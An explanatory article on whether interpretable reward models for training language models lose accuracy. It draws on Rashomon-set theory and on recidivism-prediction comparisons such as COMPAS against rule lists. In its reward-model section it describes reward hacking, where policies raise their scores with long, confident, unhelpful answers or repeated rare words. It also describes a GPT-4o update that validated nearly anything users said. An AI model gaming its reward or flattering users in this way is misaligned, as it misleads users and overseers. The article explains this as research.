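# The Accuracy Cost of Interpretable Reward Models, and When It Matters

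## What a reward model does and which parts of it can be made transparent

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI system's output and so stands in for human judgement during training. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants. The system being trained is called the policy. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Most reward models are large neural networks, and nobody can tell from looking at such a network why it scored one response above another. Some researchers have therefore built transparent (more often called "interpretable") reward models, whose scores a person can trace to named inputs and a readable rule for combining them. Making a reward model readable in this way might reduce its accuracy. How much accuracy is lost, and whether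 the loss matters, depends partly on which part of the model is made readable.

### Why developers train against a learned score

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so developers train the model further with a different target. For some tasks the target is easy to state, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats training on such verifiable rewards as one established part of the process. No such check exists for advice or a short story. According to Lambert, the core problem is that nobody can write a clearly defined loss function (the quantity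 that training reduces) for human preferences.

People can recognise the behaviour they want even when they can't specify it in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensors would probably produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. A person could score every attempt instead, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes constant human feedback impractical. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict human judgements and used its predictions to train the policy. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

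### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that people had written. The rest of the procedure has three steps.

The first step is to collect preferences. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people prefer.

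The next step is to fit the reward model to the pairs. The usual design takes a language model, removes the layer that predicts words, and puts in its place a small "linear head" that turns the network's internal activity into one number. The link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

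P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 82% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if people preferred A and 1.70 if they preferred B.

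People also make careless mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people pick between the two options at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

In the last step the policy trains against the fitted reward model. It writes a response, receives a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, so that the policy in effect maximises

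r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π₀ the model before this step and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is least trustworthy on text unlike anything in its training data. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and has many settings that can go wrong, so researchers often replace it with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first. The method leaves the policy unchanged, as Lambert points out, but it still selects for whatever the reward model scores highly, and more strongly as n grows. Researchers can therefore use it to see, with little compute, what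 optimisation against a given reward model would do.

### How to tell whether a reward model is any good

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs not used in training for which the model ranks the response people preferred first. Guessing gives 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on the preferences of labellers who had supplied training data and 69.6% on the preferences of other labellers. The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In this setting, a reward model that scores well below 100% can therefore predict a labeller's preferences about as well as another labeller would.

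Pairwise accuracy ignores the margin between scores, so a pair scored 2.0 and 0.5 counts the same as a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50. It also does not directly measure the policy. In a lecture accompanying the textbook, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model learns to approximate data that only partly captures what people want.

Optimisation widens the gap between a reward model's score and what people want. In reward hacking, a policy raises its proxy reward, the score that training optimises, while the quality that the score was meant to measure stalls or falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, a policy that hacks its reward also earns higher scores on new prompts, and Lambert attributes the problem to the score. Examples include long, confident responses that help nobody and the repetition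 of rare words that happen to raise a reward model's output. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update that made the model validate nearly anything a user said, and Lambert's *Lecture 9* dates the rollback to three days later. Offline benchmarks had looked good, but one added training signal had overpowered the main rewards.

To detect hacking, researchers need a reference reward, a more trusted score that the policy never trains on. Human judgement is the natural choice but costs too much to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxies. Much of the later work on transparent rewards copies this setup.

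A short, readable reward can still be hacked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It shows that a designer usually cannot guarantee this by leaving terms out of the reward. It also proves that, across the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random among actions), a proxy and a true reward can meet the condition only if one of them is constant. Any useful reward is therefore hackable in principle, whether it is a formula of three terms or a network of billions of parameters. However, real training does not cover all possible policies, so the theorem does not show how soon hacking begins or how much damage it does.

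### Two places where opacity can sit

An ordinary reward model reveals little about how it reaches its scores. In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 essay on Interconnects, Lambert fed growing fragments of one sentence to a publicly available reward model. The score fell from 2.17 for "I love to" to −0.39 for "I love to walk", then rose to 2.31 for "I love to walk the dog", though nothing visible in the words explains these changes.

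Any score for a text involves two operations. Something must turn the text into numbers, and something must turn those numbers into one. The simplest readable way to do the second is a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

Each s is an attribute score, a number for one named quality of the response such as helpfulness or length, and each w is a fixed weight. Suppose helpfulness has weight 0.5 and length 0.2. Response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for length, and response B scores 1 and 4. The totals are 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B, so B wins. We can see why from the arithmetic, since B loses 0.5 to A on helpfulness but gains 0.6 on length. A designer who dislikes that result can set the length weight to zero. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) motivates its design with a similar case, a score that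 is 40% helpfulness and 60% length.

An interpretable reward model is transparent mainly because the quantities it sums have names. An opaque reward model also ends in a weighted sum, computed by its linear head. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined one widely used model in which the sum runs over 4,096 unnamed internal quantities.

Hand-computed features come closest to transparency in both places. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) started with a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100. Training on that reward alone produced repetitive text, so they multiplied it by the share of three-word sequences that are unique. A response of 200 words with 90% unique sequences earns 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. They multiplied the terms because this worked better than adding them, and a product is as easy to follow as a sum. Neither term depends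 on the question, so policies drifted off topic, and Kim and Seo added a third factor for relevance, which a neural text encoder computes. For questions with a definite answer, they dropped the length term and rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead. They used GPT-4 to sort the questions into the two types, then checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with about 83%. Even this reward therefore has opaque parts, which were added because counting words was not enough.

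Most designs accept opaque scoring from the start. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to rate each response on 13 attributes, including factuality, readability and bias, and added length as a fourteenth. They then fitted 14 weights to human preferences by logistic regression, which amounts to the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the network. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict 19 attribute scores and used a second, smaller network to set the weights for each prompt, reasoning that safety should count for more in a dangerous request than in a mathematics problem. A reader can see the weights for any prompt but not why the second network produced them.

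Two other families have the same basic structure. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a linear head to a few active features out of many inside the network. GPT-4o names the features afterwards. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted sum of a language model's grades on written criteria.

| Design | How the text becomes numbers | How the numbers become a reward |
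|---|---|---|
| Hand-computed features (Kim and Seo) | Readable formulas for length and repetition; a neural encoder for relevance | Readable product, with a rule for each question type |
| Attribute scores, fixed weights (Go and colleagues) | Opaque: a prompted language model | Readable weighted sum |
| Attribute scores, changing weights (Wang and colleagues) | Opaque: a trained network | Visible weights, which a network chooses |
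| Sparse features with a linear head (Zhang and colleagues) | Opaque; another model supplies the names | Readable weighted sum |
| Written rubric (Gaebler and colleagues) | Readable criteria; opaque grading | Readable weighted sum |
| Single score | Opaque | Weighted sum over unnamed quantities |

Except for the first row, every design that its makers call interpretable is transparent mainly in the right-hand column. A person can learn that helpfulness has a weight of 0.5 without learning why a response got a 4 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to rewards built from attribute scores, and Wang and colleagues provide evidence for it. Most of the 19 attributes Wang and colleagues used correlated highly with verbosity, so even a score labeled "helpfulness" partly reflected length, and they subtracted a verbosity term from each attribute before combining them. In defense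 of attribute scores, Go and colleagues argue that "is this text easy to read?" is easier than "is this text preferable?", both for a language model to answer and for a person to check. How much this helps depends on whether anyone checks the answers.

### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

Another approach leaves the opaque model unchanged and explains it afterwards, but such post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to what the model does. Nadaf tested one such method on two reward models, using about 695 pairs of responses for each. The method splits a score exactly into contributions from the network's components. Nadaf then swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how much the score changed. If the contributions identified the causes of the score, ranking the components by contribution and by this change would give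 nearly the same order, with a correlation near 1. The average correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, Wang and colleagues' model.

The split was arithmetically correct but did not show which parts mattered, because components in a network feed into later ones and can compensate for each other. The terms of a weighted sum over attribute scores do not interact in this way, so deleting one changes the reward by exactly that term. This guarantee is the advantage of a transparent combination over an explanation, but it does not cover the attribute scores themselves, which may come from a network as hard to interpret as any other.

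### What "cost" can mean

Researchers most often compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, and a transparent model may agree with fewer human choices than an opaque one trained on the same pairs. Training may or may not amplify the model's errors, so the quality of the resulting policy has to be measured separately. Go and colleagues measured it by drawing 16 responses, keeping the one that each reward model scored highest, and asking the language model Claude 2 whether it beat a response picked at random. On a dataset of assistant conversations, their transparent model did better by this measure, with its choice winning 74% of the time compared with 59% for an opaque model built on the same network. On a second dataset, of questions from online forums, the results were too close to show which model was better.

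Interpretable reward models can also require more labour and computing. An opaque reward model processes a response once, while a rubric needs a grade for every criterion. Gaebler and colleagues wrote 329 criteria but used only 89, partly to reduce the expense of grading. Go and colleagues tested up to 256 responses per prompt with a scorer that needed less computing, but stopped at 16 with GPT-3.5 because their computing resources were limited. Models that learn attribute scores from human ratings need several ratings per response, whereas a comparison needs one judgement. Rewards based on hand-computed features can require less work than opaque models, as Kim and Seo's needs no preference data or reward-model training.

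## Why noisy data often admit a simple model as accurate as a complex one

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that readable models generally predict less well than complex ones. He also described a pattern in data that later researchers used to argue against this claim. Most statisticians assumed a form for the process behind their data, such as a linear equation plus random error, and then estimated its coefficients. Breiman sided with a small minority, which he put at 2%, that treated the process as unknown and judged a model only by how well it predicted new cases.

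Breiman noticed that a dataset rarely has a single best model. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible combinations, and many usually come within 1% of the lowest error while relying on different variables. Breiman found the same effect in neural networks when he trained one small network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

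Breiman also held that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. His main example was the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among 50 or 100 trees grown with some randomness, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten of his test datasets, and less than half as many on five.

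Bruce Hoadley, who built credit-scoring models at the company Fair, Isaac, disagreed in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. His scorecard, which adds up points for facts about a borrower, slightly outperformed a colleague's 2,000-weight neural network on the same data. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that a simple model can usually match a complex one. Breiman claimed that many different models often predict about equally well, and also that accuracy conflicts with simplicity. Rudin argues that these claims are not usually both true, because if many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to read. On her account, Breiman saw a conflict because the readable models he had in mind were too weak. For example, a linear model has to make the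 risk of reoffending change steadily with age, but the real risk falls and then levels off. A generalised additive model, which sums a separate curve for each variable, can follow that shape and is still readable. Breiman also judged decision trees by CART, an algorithm he co-wrote in 1984, which builds a tree by rules of thumb without searching for the best tree overall.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

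Rudin's reply draws on a theory of how many good models a dataset allows. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best one's:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

Here F is the class of models, L̂(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest such loss, and θ is the margin. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

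Rashomon ratio = size of R(F, θ) / size of F.

Suppose a class contains 100,000 decision trees, and the best one misclassifies 28% of the training cases. With θ = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 29%. If 1,000 trees do that well, the Rashomon ratio is 1%. For a class with infinitely many members, such as all linear equations, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

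Doing well on the training cases matters only as a sign of doing well on new ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore also define a true Rashomon set, based on each model's expected loss over the whole population the data came from. Researchers can't compute this set because they don't have data for the whole population. As a compromise, *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines the set by loss on validation data, which the models have not trained on.

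### Why a large set should contain a simple model

The existence argument involves a complex class of models that contains a simple class. For example, the complex class might be all linear models over many variables, and the simple class those with only a few non-zero coefficients, all whole numbers. If good models take up enough of the complex class, and simple models are spread widely enough through it, then at least one simple model should be good.

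The calculation is easiest if the simple models are a random sample of the full class. Of the 100,000 models in that class, 1,000 are good. If 526 models are drawn at random to form the simple class, each draw has a 99% chance of missing the good models. The chance that all 526 miss is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so the simple class has about a 99.5% chance of containing a good model. Reaching the same probability would take 5,156 draws if 0.1% of the models were good, and 104 if 5% were.

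The analyst still has to choose among the simple models with a limited sample. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that, if the simple class does contain a model from the true Rashomon set, the lowest training error in that class (L̂₁) is close to the lowest true error in the complex class (L*). When the loss just counts errors, their bound is

L* − √[(ln m + ln(2/ε)) / 2n] ≤ L̂₁ ≤ L* + γ + √[ln(1/ε) / 2n],

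where m is the number of simple models, n the number of training cases, γ the margin of the true Rashomon set and ε the chance that the bound fails. With 526 models, 10,000 cases and ε = 0.5%, L̂₁ is at most 2.5 percentage points below L* and at most 1.6 points plus γ above it. The draw of models and the draw of data can each fail 0.5% of the time, so the whole guarantee holds with a probability of about 99%.

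Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that it is artificial to assume the simple class is drawn at random, since nobody would choose one that way. In this version, "simple" also means only that the class has few members, so a random draw of 526 neural networks would satisfy the theorem even if nobody could read any of them.

Readable models share a form, so they might all lie in one part of the complex class, far from the good models. Another theorem in the same paper drops the random draw and assumes instead that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, so that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly. Suppose the Rashomon set is packed with as many separate balls of radius δ as will fit. Each ball has a good complex model at its centre, so it must also contain a simple one. The set therefore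 contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls. Rudin gives the example of a wiggly curve that fits the data well, which has smoother curves close to it that fit almost as well.

This version is more realistic, but its distance condition can be hard to meet. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list known results on how closely simple functions approximate complex ones, including one for functions that take a single value within each cell of a fixed grid. With N cells and d input variables, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many cells. That is four times as many for two inputs and about a million times as many for 20. A small readable model can therefore come close to a complex one when a few inputs carry most of the information, but it is much less likely to when the answer depends on many inputs together,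 as with the pixels of a photograph.

### From label noise to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large Rashomon sets that so many real datasets would have to label noise, which is variation in the recorded answer that the inputs cannot predict. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which can't be known from the data available at release.

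It might seem that random noise would affect all models alike and leave the comparison between them unchanged. Suppose a clerk flips a share ρ of the labels at random. A model that was wrong with probability e now appears to be wrong with probability

e + ρ(1 − 2e).

If the clerk flips 20% of the labels, a model with a true error rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 26%, and a model with 15% appears to have 29%. The better model still has the lower measured error, but the gap shrinks from five points to three. Such noise can therefore bring more models within a fixed margin of the best.

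Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe a longer, four-step process by which noise leads to simple models, partly through the choices analysts make.

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. The researchers prove that the variance of the loss rises with the share of flipped labels. For the model with a 10% error rate, flipping 20% of the labels raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.19. In a sample of 100 cases, its measured error would typically stray from the long-run rate by 3 points without the noise and by 4.4 points with it.

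2. Higher variance makes training error a worse guide to performance on new cases. The researchers' bound on the difference between the two contains the term √[2σ² ln(K/p) / n], where σ² is the highest variance of any model in the true Rashomon set, K is the number of models in that set, p is the chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of training cases.

3. The analyst sees the model do worse on held-out data than on training data and switches to a simpler class. To imitate this choice, the researchers added noise to four real datasets and let cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from training, choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased. With boosted trees, which add up many small trees, cross-validation chose fewer trees.

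4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. Deepening a tree creates many more bad trees than good ones, so the good ones make up a smaller share. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees or linear models with more variables. By the existence argument, an analyst who has moved to a simpler class with a larger ratio may then find an even simpler model that does as well.

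The researchers also tested the link between noise and the Rashomon set directly, keeping the model class fixed. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and, at each noise level, listed all the good decision trees up to a fixed depth. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments on trees and linear models, and the paper acknowledges that tight theoretical bounds are missing. Its classification results count only whether each answer is right or wrong. The researchers do not yet know how to extend them to losses that depend on how far a prediction falls on the right or wrong side, such as the logarithmic penalty used to fit reward models. Because the amount of data, n, is in the denominator of the bound, quadrupling it halves the term in step 2, so an analyst with many noisy labels can justify a more complex model than an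 analyst with few.

The meaning of the smaller gap depends on the source of the noise. If clerks mistyped the labels, the model with the 10% error rate is still five points better at the real task, but a test on equally noisy labels understates its advantage. If the outcome is partly random, no truer label exists, and the smaller gap is the model's full advantage. Noise may not be the only source of the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the effect to information lost when people reduce the world to data and when a model approximates that data.

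### Similar scores as a sign of a large set

Measuring a Rashomon ratio takes a lot of computing, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr looked for an easier way to tell when the ratio is large. They ran five common algorithms (logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines) on 38 classification datasets. For each dataset they also estimated the ratio by sampling hundreds of thousands of decision trees and counting those within five points of the lowest error. Wherever the ratio was large, all five algorithms scored within about five points of one another and did nearly as well on new data as on the training data. The researchers therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if many different algorithms score about the same, the Rashomon set may well be large and a search for a readable model is probably worthwhile.

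However, the rule treats similar scores as a sign of a large ratio, which doesn't follow from the finding. All the datasets with large ratios had similar scores, but some datasets with similar scores had small ratios. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest their method may understate some ratios, for example when the inputs are highly correlated.

Even the "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. At the higher ratio, an analyst would have to draw about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models at random to be as sure of including a good one as in the example with 526 models. The random version of the existence argument is therefore of no practical use on these datasets. The case for simple models has to rest on how closely they approximate complex ones and how well they perform in practice. In the experiment, logistic regression and CART matched the more complex methods wherever the ratio was large,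 so an analyst who had run all five methods would already have a fairly simple model.

The same researchers also tested progressively larger classes of models, using decision trees of depth one to seven on the 38 classification datasets and polynomials of increasing degree on 14 regression datasets. All 52 datasets showed all or part of the same pattern. At first, enlarging the class reduced the training error. Beyond a certain size, the error hardly fell further, while the Rashomon ratio dropped steeply. Models from classes of that size usually did at least as well on new data as more complex ones.

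Credit data provide a detailed example. In 2018 Hoadley's former employer, now called FICO, released a dataset for a competition to explain opaque models after the fact. The organisers believed that no accurate readable model existed. The dataset has 23 inputs describing a person's credit history and a label recording whether the person defaulted on a loan. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods on it in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*.

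| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 72.0% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine (non-linear) | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The additive risk model had the highest average and is readable. Most of the differences between methods are no larger than the variation between test samples, about two points for each method. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues also found a decision tree with only six questions and seven leaves that reached about 72%. An additive model using 11 of the inputs reached 72.3%.

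These models had similar accuracy but relied on different inputs. Scrambling one input, an external estimate of risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of the two-layer additive model by only 1%. Reading one of the transparent models therefore shows how that model scores a borrower, but not which inputs matter most for default, because an equally accurate model may rely on others.

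Simple models have also matched complex ones on data other than FICO's. Rudin found that boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression at predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, and researchers have reported similar results for predicting reoffending and several medical risks.

### Finding the simple model

Proving that a good readable model exists does not show how to find it. Rudin's essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) acknowledges that such models "may be hard to find through optimization". Finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore recommends running many ordinary algorithms first to judge whether the harder search is worth attempting.

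A large Rashomon ratio makes a good model easier to find, which is why *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) studies the ratio as a sign that learning will need less training. But the model found this way may be unreadable, so an analyst who wants a readable one has to search for it specifically.

This search has become much faster. Rudin reports that current algorithms find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and the seven-leaf credit tree took 8.1 seconds. Some algorithms now list all the good sparse trees for a dataset, so a user can choose among them. Part of the accuracy loss that Breiman measured may therefore have come from CART's search method, which could miss good trees.

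Comparisons between simple and complex models also depend on how much effort goes into each. Bradley Efron, another statistician who commented on Breiman's paper, warned that researchers can easily cheat without meaning to, by choosing favourable examples or by tuning a new method more carefully than an old one. His warning applies to Breiman, who was comparing his own new forests with an older algorithm, and to the credit results, because Rudin, Zhong and colleagues develop readable models and ran the opaque ones themselves.

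### Problems with little noise

Rudin argues that simple models can match complex ones when the data are noisy enough to produce a Rashomon effect and a simple class can approximate the complex one. Rudin calls a problem noisy if the same inputs can come with different labels, as when two borrowers with identical records differ in whether they repay. In a non-noisy problem, the inputs determine the label, as when the label is whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin counts computer vision and natural language processing as non-noisy, and accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate both.

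Breiman's own results partly fit this division. The single tree misclassified 12.4% of letters and the forest 3.4%. For handwritten digits, the error rates were 17.1% and 6.2%. On the diabetes dataset, where even the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time, the single tree was only 1.1 points worse. An exception is a dataset of 214 glass samples, where the forest was wrong 22% of the time but beat the single tree by 8.4 points.

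A problem with little noise doesn't always need a complex model either. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found some datasets in which a single yes-or-no question could separate the classes.

A problem can also meet the noise condition without meeting the approximation condition, or the reverse. Suppose a neural network mislabels 2% of photographs and a small decision tree over the raw pixels mislabels 40%. If somebody flips 20% of the labels at random, the formula above gives apparent error rates of 21.2% for the network and 44% for the tree. The gap narrows from 38 points to about 23, but the tree is no better at classifying the photographs. Credit records suit simple models partly because people have already reduced each borrower's history to a few informative numbers, whereas the tree in this example has only raw pixels.

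Under Rudin's definition, an opaque model that always gives the same output for the same input produces labels without noise. A simple model might match the opaque model's accuracy on noisy real outcomes, but the noise argument gives no reason to expect that it could copy the opaque model's outputs. Human preferences between two texts are harder to place in Rudin's division, because the inputs are language but the labels are noisy.

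## Predicting reoffending: short scores against proprietary and machine-learned ones

Whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends on many things that no record contains, so a simple model should predict it about as well as a complex one. Researchers have tested this by comparing short, readable scores with models that are opaque, either because a company keeps them secret or because they are too complex to read. A secret model may be quite simple, so if a short score matches its accuracy, that shows that secrecy adds no accuracy but doesn't show what complexity adds.

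### COMPAS and the Broward County data

The best-known proprietary score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which US courts consult when they decide on bail and sentences. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the company that owns COMPAS, Equivant, bases the score on 137 questions, such as how many of a defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Scores of 1–4 mean low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS has been used to assess more than a million people since 1998.

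Outsiders can test COMPAS because the news organisation ProPublica published scores from Broward County, Florida, and defendants' later arrests. The data most researchers use cover 7,214 people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS* found that the software wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online, using 1,000 of these defendants. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), 400 participants each read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. They predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for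 COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that this difference, though small, is statistically significant. It was no longer significant when Dressel and Farid used the majority answer of the 20 people who had read each description.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to the seven facts in the descriptions, and it was right 66.6% of the time. A second regression used only age and the number of previous convictions, and Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives its accuracy as 67%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) fitted a similar two-input model to the other 6,214 defendants and tested it on the same 1,000. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, meaning it gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk than a randomly chosen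 non-reoffender about 72% of the time. AUC is therefore similar to the pairwise accuracy of a reward model.

Comparing a two-input score with COMPAS's 137 inputs exaggerates how much information COMPAS wastes. Holsinger and colleagues note that few of the answers about changeable circumstances count towards its overall risk score. Those answers can also help a probation officer decide whether someone needs drug treatment or job training, which a score based on age and convictions cannot do.

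### A rule list in place of a score

A logistic regression still requires a calculator. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a model that needs no arithmetic. Their algorithm, CORELS, found this list for the Broward data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
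3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

For a woman of 22 with two prior offences, the first rule does not apply but the second does, so the list predicts that she will reoffend. If she were 24 with the same record, none of the first three rules would apply, and the list would predict that she will not. Anyone can see that only her age changed the prediction, and can argue about whether two years should matter so much.

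CORELS searches for the rule list that minimizes training errors plus a small penalty for each rule. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total each unfinished list could reach if completed. If that total is higher than that of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that extends it. When no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably optimal. The proof covers only the training data and the candidate rules the researchers supplied, so they still had to measure accuracy on new cases.

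Over ten test samples, the rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, each with a standard deviation of about two points. Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other algorithms, including random forests, boosting and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. They left most of these algorithms on default settings and gave them the same kind of yes-or-no inputs as CORELS, such as whether a defendant was aged 21 to 23. A more carefully tuned model with exact ages might have done somewhat better.

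### Results from other places

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) extended the comparison from one county to prisoners released in 15 states. It used SLIM, a method that adds up whole-number points and predicts a new arrest if the total passes a threshold. The researchers found that even models this tightly constrained could perform surprisingly well. They said the main drawback was the extra computing needed to find the best points.

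*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared models that predict six types of crime over six months and two years, using data from Broward County and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted as well as the opaque ones, and more accurately than COMPAS and the Arnold PSA, a public score with nine factors. One of the methods, RiskSLIM, produces a table of points and a formula that turns the total into a probability. It was stable in Kentucky, where training on five overlapping samples gave the same table each time for two-year drug and violent offences.

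However, Wang, Han and colleagues concluded from their geographic analysis that each place needs its own model, so a readable score may become less accurate when another state adopts it. Local training may also explain some of the short models' success against COMPAS. They were trained on data from Broward defendants, whereas COMPAS dates from the 1990s and is used by courts across the country.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) avoid this problem by training a readable model, SLIM, and an opaque one, the boosted-tree method CatBoost, on the same records from Catalonia. The records cover about 17,500 prison releases from 2010 to 2019, with 43 facts about each prisoner. They trained both models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They also tested RisCanvi, the score that Catalan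 prisons have used since 2009. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| SLIM | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |

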